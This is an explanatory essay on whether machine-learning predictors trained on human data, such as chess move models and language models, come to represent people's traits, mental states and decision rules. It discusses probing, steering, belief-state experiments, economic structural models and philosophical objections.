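# Do predictors trained on human-generated data model the people behind the data?

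## What it means for a predictor to model people

Many machine-learning systems learn from records of human behaviour by predicting the next word in a document, move in a game, price in a market or item in a shopper's basket. Such a system is a *predictor*. Its records contain what people wrote, played or bought, but not their abilities, beliefs and aims. Researchers in machine learning and economics both ask whether a predictor comes to model the people themselves, but they often mean different things by a model of a person.

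Chess offers a small, well-measured case. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on 16 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters in standard notation, beginning for instance "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the network's only task was to predict the next character. It had no board, no rules and no information about who was playing. But a weak player leaves a queen undefended where a strong one would not, so a person guessing the next move would do better with some idea of how good the players are. Skill is a *latent variable* here, meaning that it shapes the data but isn't recorded in it. This raises the question of whether a network trained only to predict characters could learn to estimate skill, and whether it could also represent what a player has noticed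 on the board or how that player would act under different rules.

The answer matters because a language model that represents the aims of the people who wrote its training text can reproduce their bad aims as well as their good ones. It also matters for privacy, because a network might internally represent a writer's age or politics even if the writer never stated them. A government or central bank that uses forecasts to set rules needs to know whether those forecasts will still hold once people respond to the rules.

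### Training, probes and steering

Training by prediction is a long run of small corrections. Given the characters so far, the network outputs a probability for each possible next one; Karvonen's networks had 32 to choose from. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the character that actually came next, and adjusts the network's weights (25 million of them in the smaller network, 50 million in the larger) so that this character would have had a higher probability. In symbols, it lowers the loss

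$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the character at position $t$. Nothing in the formula mentions a player. If an estimate of skill helps to lower the loss, training may produce one, and if it does not help, nothing pushes the network towards it. Large language models go through the same procedure with words or parts of words, before any later tuning. As Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, points out, their training text likewise comes without direct evidence of its authors' internal states.

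A network computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, between its input and its output. In Karvonen's networks, each layer outputs 512 activations for every character. Any information about the players that affects the prediction has to pass through these activations. A *representation* of skill would be a pattern in the activations that carries information about skill in a form the rest of the network can use.

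To look for such a pattern, researchers train a second, much simpler model on the activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, called these simple models probes, and stressed that a probe only measures: it has no effect on the training of the network under study. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, write the linear probe as

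$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b).$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$, while $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns. The function $g$ turns the result into a prediction $\hat{y}$, either a quantity or a set of class probabilities. For chess skill, a researcher takes games whose players have known Elo ratings (the standard numerical measure of chess strength), runs them through the network, and fits $W$ and $b$ so that $\hat{y}$ matches the ratings as closely as possible. Researchers use a linear probe because it can do little more than take a weighted sum, so if it succeeds, the network has probably already done most of the computation. With a more powerful probe, it is difficult to tell whether the activations encode the variable or the probe computes it from partial information in them.

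A probe's raw score means little by itself, because some of the information may lie on the surface of the input. Interpreting it requires a *floor*, the score that simple features of the input can produce without the trained network. Karvonen approximated this floor using networks with random weights. Probes sorted weak players from strong ones with 90.5 per cent accuracy on the trained network and 69.3 per cent on the random one, so the evidence is the 21-point gap. Barez and colleagues describe another check, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A small difference means that the probe may have succeeded because of its own capacity to fit labels.

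Even a careful probe shows only that information is present. Activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. This is among the objections that led Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, to review the method critically, and it is why researchers follow probes with interventions. In *steering*, they add a chosen direction $v$ to the activations and watch the output:

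$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v,$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. The direction can come from the probe's own weights. It can also be a difference of averages: Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. If adding this direction makes the network play better and subtracting it makes it play worse, as happened, then the direction influences the choice of move.

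The opposite intervention deletes information. Where $w$ is the probe's direction, the researcher replaces $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

which leaves nothing along that direction for later layers to use. If predictions then get worse, the deleted component contributed to them. If nothing changes, the result is inconclusive, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. Steering has weak points of its own. Too large an $\alpha$ made Karvonen's networks output illegal moves and random characters. More generally, Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found on one dataset may not work on another, and that a single push can shift several features at once. They treat successful steering as evidence of influence, which falls short of an explanation of how the network arrives at its output.

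### Traits, mental states and decision rules

If probing and steering agree, and a network does represent chess skill, then it has modelled the player in the sense that it *represents a trait*, which is one of several possible senses. A trait is a lasting property of a person, such as skill, age or political leaning, and it can be coarse or fine. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) observes that existing human-like chess models capture how players of a given strength tend to play but fail to reproduce particular champions. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), on chess models that imitate individual players, separates persona, the identity of one specific player, from playing style, a broad category such as "attacking" or "positional", and notes that the chess world does not agree that style exists at all. This disagreement is a problem for probing,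 because a probe can detect only a trait that someone has already defined and labelled, and a label may predict moves fairly well without corresponding to anything definite in the person.

A predictor could also *represent mental states*, meaning what a person believes, wants or intends at a given moment. A chess player may be preparing an attack without having noticed a threat to her queen, and two moves later both facts may have changed. Andreas describes writing with a scheme from the philosophy of action, in which a person's beliefs and desires give rise to an intention, and the intention gives rise to words. The training text contains only the words. For a predictor to represent mental states, its activations would have to carry information about the beliefs, desires and intentions behind the words, and its output would have to depend on that information.

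A fixed trait is easy to mistake for a mental state, which can change. In a toy experiment, Andreas generated encyclopedia articles by three types of imaginary author: one believed a set A of statements, another believed a set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. From the activations at the fifth token of an article (a token is the unit of text that the network processes), a linear probe recovered the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89 per cent of what it generated was A-type. The probing and steering results agree well, but each author's beliefs are fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether a network would track a belief that changes within a document.

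Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves partly from the players' ratings, reproduces novices' mistakes while its activations still carry information about the threats the novices missed (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026, *Playing Dumb*). Jiao and colleagues collected positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder when the rating is low and the best move when it is high. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, including threats to individual pieces. The probes' average accuracy was about 96 per cent and barely changed with the rating, so they give no evidence that the network loses track of threats at low ratings, as a beginner does. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final output layer, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent, so the information needed for the better move was already in the network. The activations might also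 represent the fact that the player has not noticed the threat, but the probes did not test for this because their labels were facts about the board.

The remaining sense is to *represent a decision rule*, meaning how a person's actions depend on circumstances, including circumstances that have not yet occurred. Maia-2 shows how a model can have a trait, in this case the skill rating its designers supply, without representing a decision rule. Suppose a tournament's organisers announce that a draw will count as a loss for both players. Weak and strong players alike would start to avoid draws, and would turn down repetitions of moves that they would have accepted the week before, though their skill would not have changed. Maia-2's predictions would stay the same, because it takes in only a board position and two ratings. A language model could take the announcement as input, and a fair test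 would have to supply it, since the players heard it too. Measuring how well the model represents skill cannot show whether its forecast would then move in the right direction.

### Agents adapt to consequences

A causal definition of agency makes this last sense more precise. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is similar to the rock in this respect. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, although its designers would have built a different one had they known. People clearly count as agents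 on this definition. Only their agency matters here, so the predictor need not be an agent itself.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The squares are icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore yields cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and going left yields it with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left.

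Suppose a predictor is trained on recordings of this mouse from before the change. The mouse went right every time, so the forecasts "right" and "whichever side gives the better chance of cheese" both fit the recordings perfectly. More recordings under the same conditions would not help to choose between them. Once the cheese has moved, the forecast "right" fails every time.

A decision rule is much harder to represent than a trait because much of it concerns things the person has never done. A researcher can check a trait against a label, such as a rating, and can at least try to do the same for a mental state. But a predictor might represent the mouse's present intention to go right without representing how that intention depends on where the cheese is. It could still learn the rule from more varied data. Recordings with the cheese sometimes on the left would rule out "always right", and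 the written record of human life covers far more varied conditions than any one maze. A predictor should be able to pick up more of a decision rule when the relevant circumstances varied more in its data.

This point also distinguishes human data from much other data. Machine learning methods often rely on the assumption that the mechanisms behind a dataset are independent, so that changing one leaves the others the same. For example, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way whether a country is flat or mountainous. Kenton and colleagues show that the assumption fails for an agent's decision rule, because the mouse's way of choosing changes when the place where the cheese tends to be changes.

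*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), a formal treatment of cause and effect among strategic players, distinguishes interventions made before agents settle on their decision rules from those made after. If the chess organisers secretly changed the value of a draw after play had finished, the moves would be the same and the old forecast would still hold. The forecast fails when the players know about the change in time to act on it.

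### Reduced-form and structural models

Economists have long made a related distinction between reduced-form and structural models. A *reduced-form* model captures relations in past data without separating people's aims from their circumstances. A *structural* model derives behaviour from aims and constraints, so an economist can solve it again under new rules. "Always right" is a reduced-form forecast of the mouse, while a structural forecast would start from its wanting cheese. Low and Meghir, in *The use of structural models in econometrics*, see the analysis of counterfactual policies as the main gain of the structural approach. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls an equation structural when the analyst assumes that it answers counterfactual questions and that its parameters stay the same as outside conditions change. The gain depends on these assumptions,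 which may be false.

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, restates the distinction for machine learning. Let $x$ be the state of an economy, $\varepsilon$ a random shock, and $\pi_\psi$ a policy, such as a central bank's interest-rate rule with settings $\psi$. The next state is then

$$\Gamma_\psi(x, \varepsilon) = G(x, \pi_\psi(x), \varepsilon; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for preferences and technology. A reduced-form learner fits $\Gamma_\psi$ in one piece, with the old policy baked in. A model that has kept $G$ separate can put a new policy in place of the old one, which is the remedy that the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of policy forecasting calls for. Xu adds a qualification that matters whenever people look ahead. What they do today depends on the policy they expect tomorrow, so $G$ itself shifts when the policy changes, and swapping in the new policy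 is no longer enough. Someone has to work out afresh how people would behave under it.

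## The view that good prediction requires a model of people

On one view, a system that predicts human data well enough must model the people behind the data, because their abilities, beliefs and aims help determine what the data contain. For language models, Andreas argues that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far. Andreas also argues that these representations affect the words the model produces, much as an author's state of mind affects what the author writes.

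### Authors behind a text

A training set combines the writing of people with different beliefs and desires. Together, their writing contains many contradictions, but a single document usually has one author, who mostly stays consistent from one sentence to the next. Andreas imagines a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, so a model would probably predict the rest badly if it continued the text as the average writer would. It would predict better if it had some information about what else a person with this belief tends to believe.

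His toy encyclopedia, with its three types of author, illustrates the idea on a small scale, and he adds three findings from models trained on real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units still predicted whether a review's rating was positive or negative, with 92 per cent accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews to match. This is good evidence that the network represents the attitude a text expresses, but weaker evidence that it represents the reviewer, since an attitude to one product is a small part of a person.

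The second finding concerns belief. In 2021 Li and colleagues gave language models text adventures and simple laboratory protocols, and trained linear probes to read the state of the objects in them from the models' representations. The probes reached up to 97 per cent accuracy, even for facts the text implied but didn't state. When the researchers edited the representation of a full beaker to represent an empty one, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out. Andreas treats this as a representation of belief. But the characters in these texts are seldom wrong about the objects around them, so "the beaker is empty" and "the character believes the beaker is empty" would nearly always have the same label.

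As evidence about desires, Andreas cites TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Lin and colleagues found that a model answered about 38 per cent of them truthfully after a neutral introduction. This rose to 58 per cent when the introduction attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to tell the truth, and fell below 20 per cent when the introduction was full of conspiracy theories. The models evidently adjust to the sort of author the context suggests. However, the experiment measured only answers, and a model that had merely learned that sober text tends to follow sober text would shift in the same direction. Andreas describes the evidence as "narrow slices useful for specific tasks", and the models he had in 2022 were much weaker than today's.

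### Bolder versions

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. For human text, that reality includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, which he said a model could deduce from prediction. He also thought that a good enough model could work out what a person of exceptional insight would do, even if no such person had ever lived. In a talk that Stanford eCorner published as *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding". If that is a definition, then any model that predicts people well understands them, and looking inside it could not show otherwise. The claim can be tested only if understanding requires something more than accurate prediction, such as a representation of what a person believes.

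In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues think of a language model as having internal states that represent aspects of the world. Given some text, the model infers which states most likely produced it, then uses them to predict what would probably come next. They find it implausible that a capable model would simulate only an author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. A good predictor would need to represent those surroundings too, in less detail the further they are from the writing. Hubinger and colleagues present this as a plausible account, and list a loose collection of heuristics among the alternatives.

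Researchers who describe language models as simulators also distinguish the model from the characters in its text. The same model can continue a game played by a novice or a champion, and a statement given by an honest witness or a liar. In their view, the beliefs and aims belong to the characters, and the model doesn't have to share them. The persona selection model, an account of how chatbots acquire a stable character, builds on this distinction.

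### Why it pays to infer the kind of person

The common core of these arguments is a fact about probability. Suppose that each sequence in the data, such as a game or a document, comes from one person, and that people come in several kinds $k$. The best possible forecast of the next item is then

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_k p(k \mid x_{1:t})\; p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, k).$$

The first factor is the probability that the person is of kind $k$, given what they have done so far. The second is what a person of that kind would do next. The first probability changes as a game or document goes on, because each action is evidence of the person's kind. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue on these grounds that a model trained on a mixture of lasting sources has to adapt to its context.

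How much the kind matters depends on how much uncertainty it would remove. Writing $H$ for the average uncertainty about the next item, measured in bits, the value of knowing the kind is

$$I(K; X_{t+1} \mid X_{1:t}) = H(X_{t+1} \mid X_{1:t}) - H(X_{t+1} \mid X_{1:t}, K).$$

This quantity is the *mutual information* between the kind and the next item given the past. It measures how much a predictor that already has the past would improve its prediction of the next item if it were also given the kind. If the quantity is zero from the first item onwards, training provides no reason to infer the kind.

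Take a population of chess players, half of them strong and half weak. Strong players blunder on 2 per cent of their moves and weak players on 10 per cent, and for simplicity each move is independent of the others once the player's strength is fixed. Before the first move, the forecast blunder rate is 6 per cent. After ten moves without a blunder, the probability that the player is strong is

$$\frac{0.98^{10}}{0.98^{10} + 0.90^{10}} \approx 0.70,$$

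and the forecast falls to $0.70 \times 2\% + 0.30 \times 10\% = 4.4\%$. If two of the ten moves were blunders, the probability of a strong player is only about 0.07, and the forecast rises to 9.4 per cent. A predictor that ignored the past would say 6 per cent in both cases.

The gain per move from inferring a player's strength is small. There are about 0.327 bits of uncertainty about whether the first move is a blunder, and knowing the player's strength would remove 0.022 of them. By the eleventh move, the previous ten provide on average only about 0.005 of those 0.022 bits, because blunders are rare and most games look alike at first. But the gain is available at almost every move across millions of games, so training can still push a predictor towards the better forecast.

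In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning to the users whose writing ends up in training data. A predictor has to infer both which user is writing and what state that user is currently in. In principle, then, the mixture argument covers changing mental states as well as lasting traits.

### A counting rule makes the same forecasts

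The step from inferring a kind to modelling a person is harder to justify. In the chess example, every clean move multiplies the odds that the player is strong by $0.98/0.90 = 49/45$, and every blunder divides them by five. After $b$ blunders in $n$ moves, the forecast blunder rate is therefore

$$r(b, n) = 0.02 + \frac{0.08}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^{b} \left(\frac{49}{45}\right)^{n-b}}.$$

A program could keep two counts, put them into this formula and make exactly the same forecasts as one that modeled strong and weak players, without representing any player itself.

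What the best forecast does require is a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) states the condition for the next item as

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1} \mid s(x_{1:n})),$$

where $s$ is the summary, and argues that the internal state of a perfect predictor should represent such a statistic. The two counts satisfy the condition, and so does the probability that the player is strong. A probe would have trouble telling which of them a network uses. The forecast blunder rate equals $0.10 - 0.08 \times p(\text{strong})$, so a linear probe for "probability that the player is strong" would succeed perfectly on a network that held only its forecast of the next blunder.

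The same data could also come from a population without strong and weak players. Suppose all players are identical and each starts with a 6 per cent chance of blundering. A blunder on the first move rattles them and raises the chance to 8.7 per cent, while a clean first move settles them and lowers it to 5.8 per cent. If their chances keep following $r(b, n)$, these players produce every sequence of blunders and clean moves exactly as often as the mixed population does, so an observer could not tell the two populations apart from any number of such games.

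The two populations would, however, react differently to an accident. Suppose a player's hand slips on the mouse, resulting in a terrible move. A player of fixed skill is no more likely to blunder next time, but a player who is easily rattled might be. A predictor that had learned only $r(b, n)$ would count the slip as a blunder and forecast a higher chance of another for both players, which would be right for the easily rattled player and wrong for the player of fixed skill. A model could predict the original games perfectly under either account of the players.

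### Belief states inside transformers

A network might still carry something like the probabilities in the mixture formula, even if the formula doesn't force it to. Researchers have looked for them in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, using artificial data for which they can calculate the best forecast exactly. The data come from a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the process but sees only the symbols can work out a probability for each hidden state. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities the *belief state*. If the current belief state is the row of numbers $\eta$, then after symbol $x$ it becomes

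$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. The chess example is a special case in which the two hidden states, strong and weak, never change during a game.

Shai and colleagues first used a process with three hidden states and three symbols. An observer's possible beliefs about the current hidden state form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from its 64 final-layer activations to these belief states. The fractal appeared in the mapped activations, emerging gradually over training, and vanished when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which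 input. But in this process each belief state corresponds to its own next-symbol forecast, and a linear map converts one into the other. As with the blunder rate, the probe therefore cannot show whether the activations represent the belief states or only the forecasts.

Their second process avoids this problem. It emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit but different forecasts for later ones. The distances between belief states in the transformer's activations closely followed the distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed the distances between next-digit forecasts much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). The transformer therefore retained information that did not affect its next-digit forecast.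 Training on the next symbol can encourage this because that information may help predict later symbols. By the same logic, a chess predictor might distinguish between two players who are equally likely to blunder on the next move but would handle an endgame differently.

The transformer keeps a summary of the whole future in a form that a linear map can read, which is more than the counting objection might suggest. The objective alone does not guarantee this linear form, which depends on the solutions that training tends to produce. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the three-digit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

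The experiments do not show that a network identifies what produced its data. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and they expect networks to learn beliefs over the states of the smallest one. For the rattled chess players, the smallest such model has two states, which look just like "strong" and "weak". A network trained on their games might well represent the probability that a player is strong, although every player in that population is the same. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that the most compact predictive model for some sequences uses the mathematics of quantum states, and that trained networks matched that geometry better than the geometry of classical approximations. The networks had found a compact description of the sequences, which is different from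 finding their physical cause.

Two newer experiments move towards realistic models and text. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. With no further training, the language models' forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes on the later activations recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a chosen belief state, the forecasts moved towards those that state implied. Pushing towards a random belief did not have this effect.

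These results may have simpler explanations. In the main model tested, a rule that used only the last few letters could typically match the accuracy of the forecasts. Probes also did surprisingly well on strings in which each letter depended at most on the one before, so their high scores partly reflect structure largely unrelated to the full process. Because a belief state contains the next-letter forecast, changing the belief also changes that forecast. Balcells and colleagues could alter the rest of the belief separately and detect the change in later layers, but they leave open whether it affects predictions further ahead.

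In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a variable in ordinary-looking prose by nudging a language model's activations in one of eight directions while it wrote 400,000 short documents. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active one changed to a neighbour. He then trained a smaller transformer on the documents and probed it for the active direction, somewhat as one might probe for a writer's changing mood. The probe identified the right direction for 57.7 per cent of tokens, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer with full access to the first model and the rules of the ring, and about 12.5 per cent for guessing. The fit to the ideal observer's full set of probabilities was only moderate, at $R^2 = 0.49$.

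Jerpelea's most informative comparison was with a transformer trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. It had not been trained on the ring, yet it still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the ring documents. So most of what the probe found came from detecting the traces that each direction leaves in the text, and little came from learning how one direction follows another. If moods work similarly, a model could detect anger in a text fairly well while having learned little about what makes an angry writer calm down.

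### Whether people make the cheapest summary

The processes in the 2024 paper by Shai and colleagues had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For natural language, the researchers note, a full belief state would have more dimensions than a transformer's activations, so a language model that represents one must compress it. Defenders of the view can use this to respond to the counting rule. A counter needs little capacity when the data contain only blunders, but real games also include openings, sacrifices, time trouble and resignations, and skill affects all of them to some extent. One estimate of skill could then replace many separate counting rules.

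Modeling the author can greatly reduce how many numbers a predictor needs. Suppose that a document has 20 features, such as a technical term or a spelling mistake, each of which is present or absent. A table giving the probability of every combination needs $2^{20} - 1$ entries, or just over a million. If there are two kinds of author, and the features are independent within each kind, 41 numbers are enough. One gives the share of authors who are of the first kind, and the other 40 give the probability of each feature for each kind. A network with limited capacity is therefore more likely to learn the second description, in which the hidden variable is the kind of author.

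Training seems to favour descriptions that split the data into parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a single stream of 432 possible symbols that merged the outputs of five independent hidden processes. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. The trained transformer used about 11, although some of the networks had room for all 242. The researchers then replaced a share of the symbols with random ones, which makes separate tracking less accurate than joint tracking. The networks still moved towards the 10-dimensional solution early in training, and with heavier noise they expanded beyond it only later. If the people behind a dataset are among its separable parts, this tendency would help a network to represent them.

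Whether they are is an empirical question. The five processes were independent by design, but in real text an author's politics correlate with the website, the topic and the year. A harsh review may come from a harsh reviewer or a bad product, and a network can represent "harsh review" without representing which of the two caused it. Andreas raises the related concern that models that learn hidden variables without labels often learn the wrong ones. He suggests that even a few documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals might help.

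Richer data can also help distinguish a person from a regularity in the data. A harsh reviewer would also be harsh about the next product, even if it lacked the first one's faults. Records of games in which players complain of a mouse slip would show whether a slip makes further blunders more likely, and a predictor that could read the complaints would lose accuracy by treating slips and blunders alike. The argument that good prediction requires a model of people is therefore stronger for a language model trained on much of the written record than for a predictor of blunders.

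Even a predictor that sorts people into kinds can do so in two ways. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) trained models on mixtures of simple tasks, such as guessing draws from urns with different contents. Some models behaved as if each new task had to be one of those in training, and others as if it could be any task from the wider population. With human data, the first strategy amounts to matching a writer to authors already seen, while the second can infer what kind of person an unfamiliar writer is. Sutskever's imaginary person of exceptional insight may lie outside the population. The mixture argument gives no assurance that a model would predict such a person correctly, because no training example would have penalised a wrong prediction.

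## The view that regularities in behaviour are enough

A sceptic can accept that a good predictor adapts to whoever produced the data and still deny that it models anyone. Two tallies forecast blunders as well as a theory of strong and weak players does. Sceptics expect successful predictors in general to work the same way, by picking up regularities in what people do without modelling what they believe or want. Some also doubt that the records contain enough information to build such a model.

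### What text leaves out

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. Form is the marks on the page or the sounds in the air, and a collection of text contains only the marks. They define meaning as the relation between the form and what the speaker intends to convey, which usually concerns something outside language.

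They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how the second speaker will reply to the first. It then cuts the cable and starts replying to the first speaker in the second's place. It manages small talk well. When the first speaker describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, the octopus can send back praise, because similar messages drew praise before, though it has no idea what a coconut is. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

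Current language models can answer the question about the bear. Their training text contains a great deal about bears and improvised weapons, whereas the octopus had overheard only two people chatting, so its failure may be due more to a lack of data than to the limits of prediction. But more messages would not answer Bender and Koller's main claim, which is one of principle, because no message contains the intention behind it.

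Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, reply that intentions leave traces in which sentences people put together. They study entailment: one sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is. In their simplest case, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Writing $p(xy)$ for the probability that a speaker says $x$ and then $y$, they prove that

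$$x \text{ entails } y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad p(xy) = p(xx).$$

Let $x$ be "John has at least two cats" and $y$ be "John has a cat". Everyone who believes $x$ also believes $y$, so a speaker who has just said $x$ is as likely to say $y$ next as to repeat $x$. If $y$ is instead "John has a dog", some speakers who said $x$ will not believe $y$, so the sequence $xy$ will be rarer than $xx$.

Real people don't pick true sentences at random. The second case therefore uses *Gricean* speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of saying it. For them the condition becomes

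$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})},$$

where "end" means that the speaker stops. The left side compares going on to $y$ after $x$ with stopping after $x$, and the right side compares repeating $y$ with stopping after $y$. The two are equal when saying $y$ after $x$ is as pointless as saying $y$ twice.

The proof shows that a perfect predictor of such speakers would encode one part of meaning, entailment, and it relies on the speakers having beliefs and purposes. But entailment is a relation between sentences that holds for every speaker, so knowing it is not enough to work out what a particular speaker had in mind, which is the part of meaning Bender and Koller stress. A perfect predictor is also a long way off in practice. Merrill and colleagues estimate that checking the condition from raw counts would take about $10^{10}$ training sentences for sentences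 of four words, and about $10^{17}$ for sentences of ten. The formula also needs the probability of someone saying the same sentence twice, and people do this so rarely that getting it wrong barely worsens a model's predictions overall.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2. On standard collections of sentence pairs, it separated entailed pairs from others better than chance, and it tended to work better with models that predicted text better. But the models rated entailed sentences as more likely to come next, the reverse of what the theory required. They then searched books, news, reviews and other writing, and found that between about 0.2 and 1.9 per cent of sentences were entailed by the five before them. By their rough estimate, Gricean speakers would write such a sentence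 about once in every 100,000.

People evidently repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something, and the language models had learned this. The result partly supports both sides. Relations of meaning do affect the statistics of text, and models trained on text are sensitive to them. But the models matched what people do, whatever their reasons for doing it, while the explicit theory of the speaker was wrong.

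There is also a philosophical reply to the octopus story. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that the story has most force if only causal contact with things can make a representation be about them. Some philosophers think structure can do this too. A map represents a city partly because the points on it stand in the same relations as the places do, and researchers can test whether a network's activations match the world in the same way.

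### Accurate forecasts and bad maps

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested it with a street plan of Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the pickup and drop-off points from real New York taxi rides but generated the routes by computer. One set contained shortest routes, another contained shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third contained random walks. They trained transformers on each set to predict the next compass direction from the origin, the destination and the directions taken so far.

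By the usual measures, all three models did very well. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and linear probes recovered the taxi's current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. Ninety-seven per cent of the routes that the shortest-route model produced for new trips were the shortest possible.

The researchers then compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal for both routes, so a model with a coherent map should treat them alike. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 on a measure of this and the random-walk model scored 0.50, while the true map scores 1. When the researchers redrew the city from routes the random-walk model generated, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

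The weakness showed when the researchers forced the models to take detours. At each turn, there was a fixed chance that the researchers would replace the model's choice with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. With a 1 per cent chance, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99 to 66 per cent, and with a 10 per cent chance it fell to 6 per cent. The random-walk model did far better, still producing valid routes for 51 per cent of trips when the chance was 75 per cent.

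Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello, this time with human data. A model trained on synthetic games stayed almost perfect when the researchers forced unexpected moves on it, but a model trained on championship games failed at once. A likely reason is that champions avoid most legal positions, so their games contain little evidence about what can happen there. Like the mouse that always went right, people who know what they want leave records that cover few of the possible situations.

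A model with a good map can still produce bad routes if it loses track of its position, just as a driver can. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model and found that this was largely what had happened. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could read the taxi's position correctly from the activations at least nine times in ten. They also edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection. In 93 per cent of 200 test scenes, the model then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new position, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted a random intersection. The errors arose mostly on long, unfamiliar routes, where the signal for the current position weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position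 after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

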